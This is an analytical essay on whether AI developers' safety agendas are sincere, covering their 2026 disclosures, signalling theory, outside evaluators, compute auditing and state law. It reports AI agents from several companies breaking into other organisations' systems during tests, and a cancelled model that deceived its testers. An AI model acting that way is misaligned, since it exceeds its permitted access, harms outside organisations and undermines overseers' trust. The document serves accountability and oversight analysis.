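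### Who disclosed their agents' break-ins, and when?

In 2026, AI agents from all four companies got into other organisations' systems during tests. Admitting this also put the companies at risk of lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity. Most of the dates below come from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

| Developer | When the break-ins happened | When the company disclosed them | Did outsiders know first? |
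|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | 21 July | Yes, Hugging Face had detected the attack a week earlier |
| Anthropic | From April | 30 July | No sign that they did |
| Meta | Unclear | 5 August | Unclear |
| Google | May | 18 September | Yes, The Wall Street Journal had asked about them |

Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* recounts that Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI took responsibility for it. But Hugging Face did not know whose agents were behind it. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that the company worked this out on 20 July, so it went public within a day or so. However, OpenAI had taken about a week to notice that its own models had attacked another company.

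Anthropic has the best claim to have come forward unprompted. It reviewed 141,000 test runs, found that Claude had broken into three organisations, and announced this on its own website without naming the organisations. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April, so nearly four months may have passed before the public heard. The announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, which had presumably given every developer a reason to check its records. Anthropic could have kept quiet about what it found, but it might not have looked so soon if Hugging Face had not caught OpenAI.

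Google's disclosure looks the worst, because four months had passed and a newspaper was already asking about the break-ins. How bad it was depends on when Google found out. If Google knew in May, it stayed silent while three rivals disclosed theirs. If it discovered the break-ins during a later review, as Anthropic did, the delay was much shorter, though Google still disclosed them only after the newspaper's inquiry. Meta's case is the hardest to judge, because KTVU gives the same date for the break-in and for Meta's explanation of it.

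Since then, outsiders have sometimes reported incidents before the companies did. On 28 September the research lab Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to get into a Canadian government website. It said their behaviour was consistent with that of OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempts to the company. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. This disclosure was much larger than its first and followed a three-month investigation that began with a discovery made outside the company.

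### Does the timing support the sceptics?

Sceptics note that the companies became cautious after public embarrassments and while they were trying to attract investors. OpenAI announced its first pause four weeks after it admitted the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its shares began trading. The companies reply that they were responding to greater risks, and OpenAI said that its August pause put a commitment into action.

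The sceptics are right about the dates of OpenAI's pauses, but the dates do not establish its motive. A break-in by a company's own agents is both bad publicity and new evidence of danger, so a company would react to it whether or not it was sincere about safety. Decisions based on information that only the company had are better evidence of motive. Those based on the August tests of GPT-6 Astra partly fit that description, and those based on the internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra fit it well. Even so, OpenAI was under intense scrutiny that September, and releasing a model that deceived its testers would have put its business at risk as well as the public.

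The companies had also delayed models before the incidents of 2026. Besides the two Claude delays, OpenAI in July 2025 postponed a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) the public would be able to download. Sam Altman said the company needed more safety tests because it could not recall the weights once they were out, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*, a Greek report. But he had already postponed the same model in June after what he called an unexpected research result, so safety may not have been the only reason. Apart from the first Claude delay, the earlier delays were short or affected less important models. The companies were probably already willing to stop before the public incidents, but the incidents seem to have made them much more willing.

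Anthropic's share listing is weaker evidence for the sceptics than it first appears. Anthropic announced the delay after it had sold its shares, so the announcement could not have raised the price it received. If it had wanted to use the delay to attract buyers, it would have announced it before the sale. A sceptic could complain instead that Anthropic waited to reveal an expensive decision until it had the investors' money. The company had planned to start pretraining in November, which puts the decision uncomfortably close to the listing on the 19th. Internal records of when Amodei decided, and what he told the banks, would show whether Anthropic should have told buyers.

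Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, to $106.45. One day's trading can't show why, and investors may have been responding to something other than the delay, such as the prospect of a law that would slow Anthropic's rivals too. If investors did welcome the delay, it cost Anthropic's shareholders less than Amodei's description suggested, and an insincere company would also be happy to make a sacrifice that raised its share price.

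## What evidence would separate a sincere agenda from positioning?

Outsiders learn most from actions that a sincere company would take but an insincere one would lose too much by copying. A published agenda reveals little about a company because an insincere one can easily publish one too. Economists and sociologists worked out much of this reasoning decades ago while studying job applicants, schools and hospitals.

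Suppose, for simplicity, that a sincere company lets its agenda guide its research, while an insincere one publishes an agenda for the benefits and does the research it would have done anyway.

### Cheap talk

An agenda is mostly cheap talk, a statement that speakers can make without giving anything up, whether or not they are sincere. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses a job applicant to explain when such statements are still worth believing. Sally, the applicant, knows her own ability, but her employer does not. If she would be miserable in a job that didn't suit her, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and nobody can easily monitor her work, she wants it whatever her ability, so the employer learns nothing from her claim to have high ability.

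A developer usually gains if people think it takes safety seriously, whether or not it does. Its interests still overlap with the public's, because a disaster would hurt it too. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses situations like this, where the speaker's interests only partly match the listener's. It proves that the speaker can tell the truth, but only vaguely, by reporting which of several ranges the truth falls in. Under some further assumptions, the listener can learn more when the two sides' interests are closer.

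An example with invented numbers shows why outsiders can believe only vague statements. Suppose a company's real effort on safety lies somewhere between 0 and 100, outsiders think every value equally likely, and the company wants them to believe a figure 10 points too high. Outsiders could not rely on exact figures, because every company would add 10, and if outsiders learned to subtract 10, every company would add 20. But they could take "modest effort" to mean 0 to 30, or 15 on average, and "major effort" to mean 30 to 100, or 65 on average. A company at 20 would like them to believe 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it claims a modest effort. A company at 35 would like them to believe 45, which is closer to 65, so it claims a major one. If companies wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, the lower band would disappear and every company would make the same claim.

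Vague wording is not a sign of dishonesty, but it limits what readers can learn from an agenda that names problems and leaves out budgets. Farrell and Rabin noted that people seem to lie less than theories of strategic communication predict, so agendas may be somewhat more informative than those theories suggest.

Evidence from eBay suggests that buyers can learn to discount promises they cannot verify. In 2005 and 2006, some sellers promised charity donations that buyers could not verify, while others made verifiable donations. According to *Does Cheap Talk Affect Market Outcomes* (2019), the sellers who made unverifiable promises had lower quality ratings. Their listings were less likely to sell, mainly in the months after Hurricane Katrina, when both kinds of charity listing multiplied. When these listings did sell, they fetched higher prices, so the promises still swayed some buyers.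 If one AI developer let outsiders verify its safety spending, its rivals' unverified claims might likewise carry less weight with customers, although customers for frontier AI have far fewer sellers to choose from than eBay buyers do.

### Costly signals

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed how job applicants can prove their ability by getting an education that is more expensive for less able applicants. In its example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart when hiring. Reaching education level y costs the less productive workers y but the more productive ones only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached a certain level, y*, and 1 to everyone else.

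The less productive workers skip education if 1 > 2 − y*, and the more productive ones get it if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. Education then sorts the workers perfectly, even though in this example it teaches them nothing useful.

Cost alone does not make a signal informative. If education cost everybody the same, everybody would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing. Spence also described a stable situation in which all applicants pay for a qualification that tells employers nothing, because each would lose wages by going without it. Safety agendas may have reached that point, since every leading developer is expected to have one.

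A safety programme costs a sincere and an insincere company the same in chips and salaries, but the sincere company also wants the results. Let B be the value of the reputation that the programme earns, V the value that a sincere company puts on the safety itself, and C the cost. The insincere company runs the programme if B > C, and the sincere one runs it if B + V > C. The programme therefore tells them apart only if

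B < C < B + V

Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety programme would bring either of two companies $100 million in reputational benefit, and that the sincere company also values the safety work itself at $150 million. Running the programme would separate the sincere company from the one that is only positioning if it cost between $100 million and $250 million. Both companies would run a cheaper programme, and neither would run a more expensive one.

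### How far should a signal move an outsider's belief?

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer:

odds of sincerity afterwards = odds before × (chance that a sincere company does this ÷ chance that an insincere company does it)

The chances in the next table are invented. The outsider starts by thinking that the company is as likely to be sincere as insincere.

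| Action | Sincere companies that would do it | Insincere companies that would do it | Belief in sincerity if the company does it | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety agenda | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Accept an outside audit of safety's share of its budget | 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% |

Starting from even odds, the agenda raises the probability that the developer is sincere to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or 51 per cent. The audit raises it to 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.10), or 83 per cent. It would take about thirty documents like the agenda to match the audit, even if each were independent evidence, which documents from one communications department are not.

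A company gains almost nothing here by publishing an agenda but loses a lot by not publishing one, so even a cynical company has a reason to write one. Refusing the audit doesn't prove insincerity either, because half of the sincere companies would refuse too, perhaps to protect trade secrets.

The result depends heavily on how many insincere companies would accept the audit. If 40 per cent of them would accept it instead of 10, acceptance would raise belief that a company is sincere to only 56 per cent.

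### When policy and practice come apart

These calculations treat a company as one person. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, policies and programmes because laws, professions and public opinion expect them. These earn an organisation legitimacy and resources whether or not they improve its work. But rules adopted for legitimacy often get in the way of the work, so organisations keep the rules formally while working differently in practice, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

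They described several signs of it. The organisation sets vague goals and avoids collecting data on results, as when hospitals report that they treat patients but try to ignore how many they cure. Managers leave the work to professionals and don't look closely at it. Inspections become ceremonial, and outsiders such as boards and government agencies accept credentials at face value.

Meyer and Rowan listed research and development units among the organizations whose output is hard to appraise. Safety research fits this description better than the rest of a developer's work. It is easy to see whether a new model writes better software or sells better than the last one, but hard to say how much an alignment paper has reduced danger. A developer could therefore tightly control its product work while its safety agenda had little connection to its daily work.

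This can happen without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the good faith such organisations generate is "in no way fraudulent" and may bring out people's best efforts. They offered a theory with hypotheses for others to test, and took no position on whether loosely connected organisations do better or worse overall. A safety team that product managers leave alone may well do better research, but it can't stop a launch.

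An outsider can check whether a developer's safety agenda affects its decisions by looking at what happens after its safety staff find a problem. The useful evidence is a budget, training run or release date that changed because of their work.

### Five criteria

These ideas suggest five things that make a company's action or promise informative:

- It costs the company something scarce, such as compute or weeks of its lead over rivals, and costs more than the reputation it earns.
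- It is precise enough for outsiders to say what would count as breaking it.
- It has a date by which the company must deliver.
- Somebody outside the company can verify it.
- It is hard to reverse. A company gets credit when it makes a promise but pays only when it keeps it. If the company thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it will drop the promise before the bill arrives, the expected cost is a tenth of what it seems.

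Outside verification matters even for detailed promises. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by the watchdog group The Midas Project, quotes former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler as saying that companies should not grade their own homework. The group adds that the companies also write the grading standards.

A higher safety ranking can hide a weakened commitment. Axios reported that Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's July index, although the same index listed it among the companies that had weakened their pledges to pause.

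The table applies the criteria to cases from the companies' record.

| Case | Cost to the company | Precision | Date | Outside verification | Hard to reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety agendas | Very low | Name problems, not budgets | Rarely | Published papers only | No |
| OpenAI's 20 per cent compute pledge | Perhaps over $1 billion if kept | A share, but no total or schedule | July 2027 | None | No; OpenAI closed the team after ten months |
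| Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause | Very high if a model triggered it | Capability levels, with an escape clause | None | Little; Anthropic judged its own models | No; dropped in 2026 |
| Anthropic's estimate that safety took 6 per cent of research compute | Low | Exact figure, company's own definition | One week in July 2026 | None | It can stop reporting |
| OpenAI's study of secret misbehaviour with Apollo Research | Some embarrassment | High | Completed in 2025 | Apollo took part | Yes, it is public |
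| OpenAI's August 2026 training pause | Weeks of work on its best models | Fairly high | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Little | The lost time is gone, but training resumed |
| OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | About two and a half to seven weeks' delay | High | Due in October 2026 | No outsider had seen the tests | A replacement came out in November |
| Anthropic's delay to its next model | At least six weeks | Clear minimum, unclear test for restarting | Decision due by January | Little | Only until January |
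| Anthropic's limits on military use | The Defense Department's business | Two named uses | Open-ended | The customer confirmed the dispute | No, but it held under pressure |

None of the cases meets all five criteria. The promises that would have required the largest sacrifices were easy to drop, while the sacrifices the companies made were fairly brief. An audited budget share would do well on every criterion if a company committed to it for several years, but none of these companies is known to have offered one.

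Anthropic's limits on military use come closest to such evidence, because the Pentagon, an unfriendly customer, confirmed them by leaving. But Spence pointed out that a characteristic can be a signal for some types of job and not for others. Losing the Pentagon shows that Anthropic will give up revenue for certain limits on how people use its models. It is much weaker evidence about whether the company's alignment research gets what it needs.

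The criteria also have a perverse effect, because if critics punish only promises they can check, such as OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge, companies will learn to make promises that can't be checked.

### Ranking the signals a company could still send

An essay on LessWrong in September 2026 argued that people worried about AI were too lenient with the developers. It compared these people to a company that trusts its model because the model seems pleasant and hasn't caused much trouble yet. It argued that developers should no longer get any credit for essays, reports, non-committal statements or opaque proposals for self-regulation. It then ranked seven actions by how hard each would be to explain without assuming good faith, and for each gave the odds that at least one frontier developer would take it within a year.

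| Rank | Action | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Consistently support an American bill to pause capabilities development within three years, conditional on an international agreement | 1% |
| 2 | Spend over 1 per cent of training compute on drawing out a model's full abilities in tests, and keep a sixfold safety margin in outside evaluations | 5% |
| 3 | Give up any right to approve what outside evaluators publish | 10% |
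| 4 | Multiply its funding of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's joint safety body, by more than 100 | 30% |
| 5 | Publish an account of an incident before anyone outside discovers it | 20% |
| 6 | Back a binding law that hurts its commercial interests and that it had publicly opposed | 40% |
| 7 | Support the AI Kill Switch Act, an American bill | 60% |

The writer offered these as personal estimates with no method behind them, and asked for improvements. Some may be too low, since Anthropic's disclosure of its models' break-ins in July came close to the fifth action. Anthropic also once built a sixfold margin into its own tests, then dropped it in a later version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

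The odds mostly rise towards the bottom of the list, as they should if strong signals require sacrifice. But an unlikely action provides much evidence only when a company takes it. Suppose that 2 per cent of sincere companies and no insincere ones would back the pause bill. Backing it would prove sincerity, but failing to back it would lower an outsider's belief that a company is sincere only from 50 to 49.5 per cent.

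Giving up the right to approve evaluators' reports is probably the best signal on the list. A company with little to hide loses little by it, provided it can still protect real trade secrets, while a company with a lot to hide could lose a great deal. Spence's argument requires this difference in what the two stand to lose. A refusal would also be informative, because a sincere company would give up little by agreeing.

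### Why the test can fail

Rich companies can afford signals that would once have been convincing. A reputation for safety that could win a small start-up a few contracts might be worth billions to a company the size of Anthropic or OpenAI, but a given research programme costs the same for both. Making lies expensive does not fully solve this. In the model in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, speakers still exaggerate, and those near the top of the scale all make the highest possible claim, so listeners cannot tell them apart. Outsiders should therefore pay more attention to sacrifices of time than of money, because it is hard to buy back six weeks of lead over a close rival.

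A signal can also stop working when it is profitable for everyone. Spence noted that if education raised productivity enough relative to its cost, everyone would invest heavily in it, and it might no longer distinguish more productive workers from less productive ones. RLHF may have reached that point, since a company with no interest in safety would use it too.

Conversely, competition can make a sincere company look insincere. The Midas Project says it found a consistent pattern in which companies seem to abandon commitments that conflict with releasing a model. But a watchdog that looks for violations will find more of them than of promises kept. Even if the pattern is real, it could reflect either insincerity or a sincere company's fear that keeping a promise would give the lead to someone more careless.

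A broken promise is weaker evidence of insincerity when competition pushes sincere companies to break it too. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 per cent of sincere companies and 80 per cent of insincere ones would break a certain promise without competitive pressure. Seeing it broken would lower belief in a company's sincerity from 50 to 27 per cent. If a race with rivals raised those shares to 70 and 90 per cent, belief would fall only to 44 per cent. It therefore makes sense to look most closely at promises that rivals cannot make harder to keep, such as publishing a report on time or saying who has taken over a closed team's work, because a company that breaks those cannot blame the race.

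Sincere staff are weak evidence of a sincere organisation. The LessWrong essay observed that managers can easily convince employees that they take a problem seriously by valuing the employees' work on it. In a decoupled organisation, staff would be right to believe in their research but would overestimate its influence. Some members of OpenAI's superalignment team cared enough about the problem to resign over it, but their commitment did not get them the compute. Outsiders learn more from disputes between safety and product staff, especially from who won, than from how strongly either side believes in its work.

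Some critics treat every safety measure as more safety-washing. A commenter on Vaintrob's post wrote that what happened at Google and OpenAI was much worse than safety-washing, calling it "existential safety washing", because the mere existence of safety teams there had placated people who feared that AI would destroy humanity. But critics also blame OpenAI for closing such teams. If hiring safety researchers and dismissing them both count as evidence of insincerity, a company can't show sincerity by doing either.

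Probability theory rules this out. In the audit example, an outsider should expect the company to accept with a probability of 30 per cent, the average of 50 and 10. The outsider's belief that the company is sincere rises to 83 per cent if it accepts and falls to 36 per cent if it refuses. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, these average to the 50 per cent the outsider started with. So anyone who would think worse of a company for accepting an audit must think better of it for refusing. The commenter can avoid the contradiction by dropping the claim about motives and arguing only that the teams made people complacent. That is a reasonable accusation, but a completely sincere company could be guilty of it.

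### Can a company refute the charge?

The evidence needed depends on the charge. A charge of mislabelling is the easiest to refute, because researchers can test the work itself. A company can weaken a charge of positioning by funding research that does nothing for its image or sales, as Anthropic may have done with mechanistic interpretability.

A company can't fully prove that its agenda is sincere, but it can make insincerity unlikely. Two independent signals, each as strong as the audit, would raise a reader's belief that the agenda is sincere from 50 to 96 per cent. A critic who started at 10 per cent would reach 74. A critic who starts at zero or a defender who starts at 100 is no longer weighing evidence, so nothing the company does will change their mind.

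Critics and defenders could show that they are open to evidence by saying in advance what would change their minds. For example, before Anthropic decides in January whether to extend its training delay, critics could say which published safety results would convince them that the company had a good reason to restart, and defenders could say whether they would still trust the company if it restarted without publishing any.

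## Who outside the companies can check, and what can they see?

METR probably has the closest view of any outsider, because six of its staff have had access to Anthropic's internal systems since October 2026. The evaluators working at OpenAI see less. Neither company's published terms provide for an audit of how much compute or staff a safety agenda receives, and no American law yet requires companies to publish those figures. An investigator with legal powers could demand the records, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

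### Embedded evaluators

METR's access to AI companies grew over several years. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Alignment Forum, it said it had only tried out informal tests with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and had no formal arrangements with guaranteed access. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's risk assessment, the company gave METR unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, according to METR (2025). The next year Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about another risk report. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that this report relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see, so readers had to trust METR's judgement of them.

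In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff, but they had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, so readers can't tell whether the summary leaves out a trade secret or an embarrassing finding. Both organizations said they expected future evaluations to be more open.

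Lack of time weakened the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. The researchers had two days on site at first and six in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's.

Anthropic offered METR much better terms on 15 October. METR's staff got company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control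 over what evaluators published because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

Reports differ on whether METR can see the architecture of Anthropic's models. CNA says it is off limits, along with customer data and legally privileged information. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story, lists architecture among the things Anthropic can have removed from METR's reports. That would mean METR can see some of it. An evaluator who cannot see the architecture would have to infer from a model's behaviour whether a new design had made its written reasoning less reliable.

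OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors that signed agreements with the company in November. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and, under a preliminary agreement, test the company's monitoring again. Apollo Research will ask whether models secretly work against their developers, and Transluce will judge how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thought this looked a lot like contract work, though he noted a report that Goodfire had turned down an offer from OpenAI of over $5 billion, which suggests some independence.

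The table sets out the terms that are clearest.

| Assessor | Where and when | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Internal code, documents and some staff | A broad summary, with redactions they could not disclose |
| METR | Anthropic, from October 2026 | About what the risk assessment teams see, with exceptions | Its findings, with narrow redactions it can dispute |
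| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Material for one chapter of a risk report | What Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI, four months | Selected models, training data and approved staff | Two reports, with redactions whose effect it can explain |
| Transluce | OpenAI, six weeks from December 2026 | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected tests | Results on released models only |

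The November agreements fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It calls the agreements a first phase, and Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, so OpenAI may still keep the promise.

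The limits on talking to staff matter most for judging an agenda, because staff know which projects the company passed over. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees OpenAI has not approved, though it can ask OpenAI to approve more. It also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that managers had skipped a safety test, but OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo found no other evidence, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how that limited its conclusions. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, but it can remove confidential evidence that supports the finding.

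Transluce's contract bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public would not learn what Transluce found in a model like the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would, because it receives the full report.

Some evaluators also depend on the companies they assess. Anthropic will pay Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as an evaluator, although Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued against such overlapping interests in an open letter. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but accepts access and free use of models.

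Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the company for future access. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it had tried not to invite salient comparisons between the participating companies. According to a commenter, a footnote said that companies could leave the exercise silently and that METR had set a high bar for contesting redactions. METR stood by its conclusions but wanted clearer rules on disclosure next time.

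Government testers also depend on companies' goodwill. Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, citing the Financial Times.

Embedded evaluators can test many of the claims in a safety agenda. Apollo's work could show whether reading a model's reasoning, the method OpenAI relies on, would catch a model that was plotting against the company. But a good result would not show that OpenAI gave alignment research enough compute, or that the agenda changed what its researchers did.

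### Compute accounting

Dean and Larsen published a method for checking where the compute goes. They wanted to verify an agreed slowdown in AI development, but the same records could test a promise to spend a given share on safety. It has four steps:

1. The company logs every job that uses compute, with the number of GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour), the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. A research job also lists its code, its data and any jobs or AI agents it started. A job that serves customers records whether its output later feeds into training, and a monitoring job records what it watched.
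2. The company converts the hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work, and the company estimates how much compute sat idle.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and an estimated error rate. It also describes, say, 30 non-capabilities projects chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used.
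4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

The conversion in step 2 matters because chips differ so much in speed. If a newer chip does the work of two and a half H100s, 1,000 hours on it count as 2,500 H100-hours. Counting chips alone would overstate a team's share of computing power if it were given older chips, as OpenAI's superalignment team reportedly was.

The division between capabilities and non-capabilities work also covers the company's own use of its models. When a coding agent helps to build a more capable model, its compute counts as capabilities work. Running a model to test it for dangerous behaviour can count as non-capabilities work if the results do little to improve capabilities. Dean and Larsen admitted that the boundary has many edge cases but thought its exact position mattered little as long as companies could not use the non-capabilities share to make large advances.

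The random sample would help most in judging an agenda, because "non-capabilities" work is not necessarily safety work. Readers could compare the 30 projects with the problems the company said it would work on, and could spot capabilities research that had been mislabelled. If mislabelled projects used a tenth of the non-capabilities compute, the chance of at least one appearing among 30 independent draws would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. The chance would fall to 79 per cent if they used a twentieth, and to 45 per cent if they used a fiftieth. These figures assume that the descriptions are honest and detailed enough for a reader to recognise the mistake.

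Dean and Larsen did not think the basic method would withstand a company determined to mislead its auditors. They argued that added measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even then, though nobody had built such a system when they proposed it. If that means 6 percentage points, auditors could verify the slowdown they had in mind, in which capabilities work falls from 66 to 20 per cent of all compute, but could not verify much about safety research. Their imaginary company spends 4 per cent of its compute on non-capabilities research, which an auditor could not distinguish from nothing, or from 10 per cent. If the error is instead 6 per cent of each category, the 4 per cent would be accurate to about a quarter of a point.

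A log like this would have resolved most of the questions about OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge, but not the question of how much compute the company had secured under contract.

Dean and Larsen also wanted false reports to carry a penalty. They suggested that companies first include the figures in the safety frameworks that California law requires, and later report them in financial disclosures or under a regulation with real penalties. Executives could still lie, or staff could mislead them, but Dean and Larsen expected chief executives and boards to check the figures more carefully if a wrong one could count as a lie.

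### Grading what the companies write

Outsiders can grade published documents without inside access to the companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, and took the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company on each criterion, they gave a score, quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so companies and critics can dispute individual scores.

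Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
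| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance (who decides, and who checks them) | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The ceiling is more useful than the raw scores because it is harder to call a practice impossible when a competitor has already adopted it. A company can fairly object to the raw scores that airlines had decades to develop their methods, and Stelling and colleagues agreed that low scores may be natural in a young industry. The gap is widest in governance, where missing science is less likely to be the main obstacle. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of an executive responsible for risk.

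The study also found that most companies' frameworks addressed the risk of people losing control of AI with open research directions instead of safeguards. Alignment agendas promise to solve the problems this research addresses, so on this risk a framework often commits its company to little more than further research. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" left companies free to decide whether to pause, and outsiders often could not tell who had the final say. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

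SaferAI acknowledged that a documented commitment may not reflect what a company does, that it had checked whether commitments were present more than how good they were, and that the scoring involved subjective judgement. The first limit is the most serious for a study of safety-washing. A company could raise its score by writing a better document without changing what it does, and it would lose marks for deleting a promise it did not expect to keep, even though deleting it would be more honest. The Future of Life Institute's index has much the same weakness. SaferAI's scores also date from December 2025, two months before Anthropic rewrote its policy, so Anthropic's score of 34 per cent is out of date.

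### What the law forbids

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, is the most direct legal ban on safety-washing. It bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead people about whether they follow it. The ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

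If a company promised a fifth of its compute to alignment today with no plan to provide it, the state could argue that the promise was a misleading statement about managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI made its own pledge more than two years before the law took effect. A company that sincerely made such a promise and later changed its mind would probably be safe from this charge. A company that published only a list of research problems would probably be safe too, because a list contains little that could be false.

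The fine can reach $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. Stelling and colleagues noted that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. The New Yorker estimated that the compute OpenAI pledged was worth more than $1 billion. If that is right, a company that broke a similar promise would save more than 1,000 times the maximum fine for a single violation.

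California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that the company's promises about safety and security are deceptive, and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Bonk's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* lists the legal grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both much older than SB 53. Bonta blames "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth" over safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it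 has worked hard and openly to understand and fix it.

The case could produce better evidence than any evaluator has had, because the state can demand internal messages and budgets from before the attack. Bonta could win without proving insincerity, since the Unfair Competition Law lets him show that statements were likely to deceive the public, whether or not anyone meant them to. If OpenAI settles before a trial, much of the evidence might stay private.

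New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Violations, including false statements, can bring fines of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. An audit requirement would address a weakness in California's law, which requires companies to describe their safeguards but not to have an outsider confirm them.

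Tom's Guide reported in October that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had opened an inquiry into the whole industry. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices anywhere in the country and can compel companies to hand over documents. Its inquiry is not a finding that any company misled the public.

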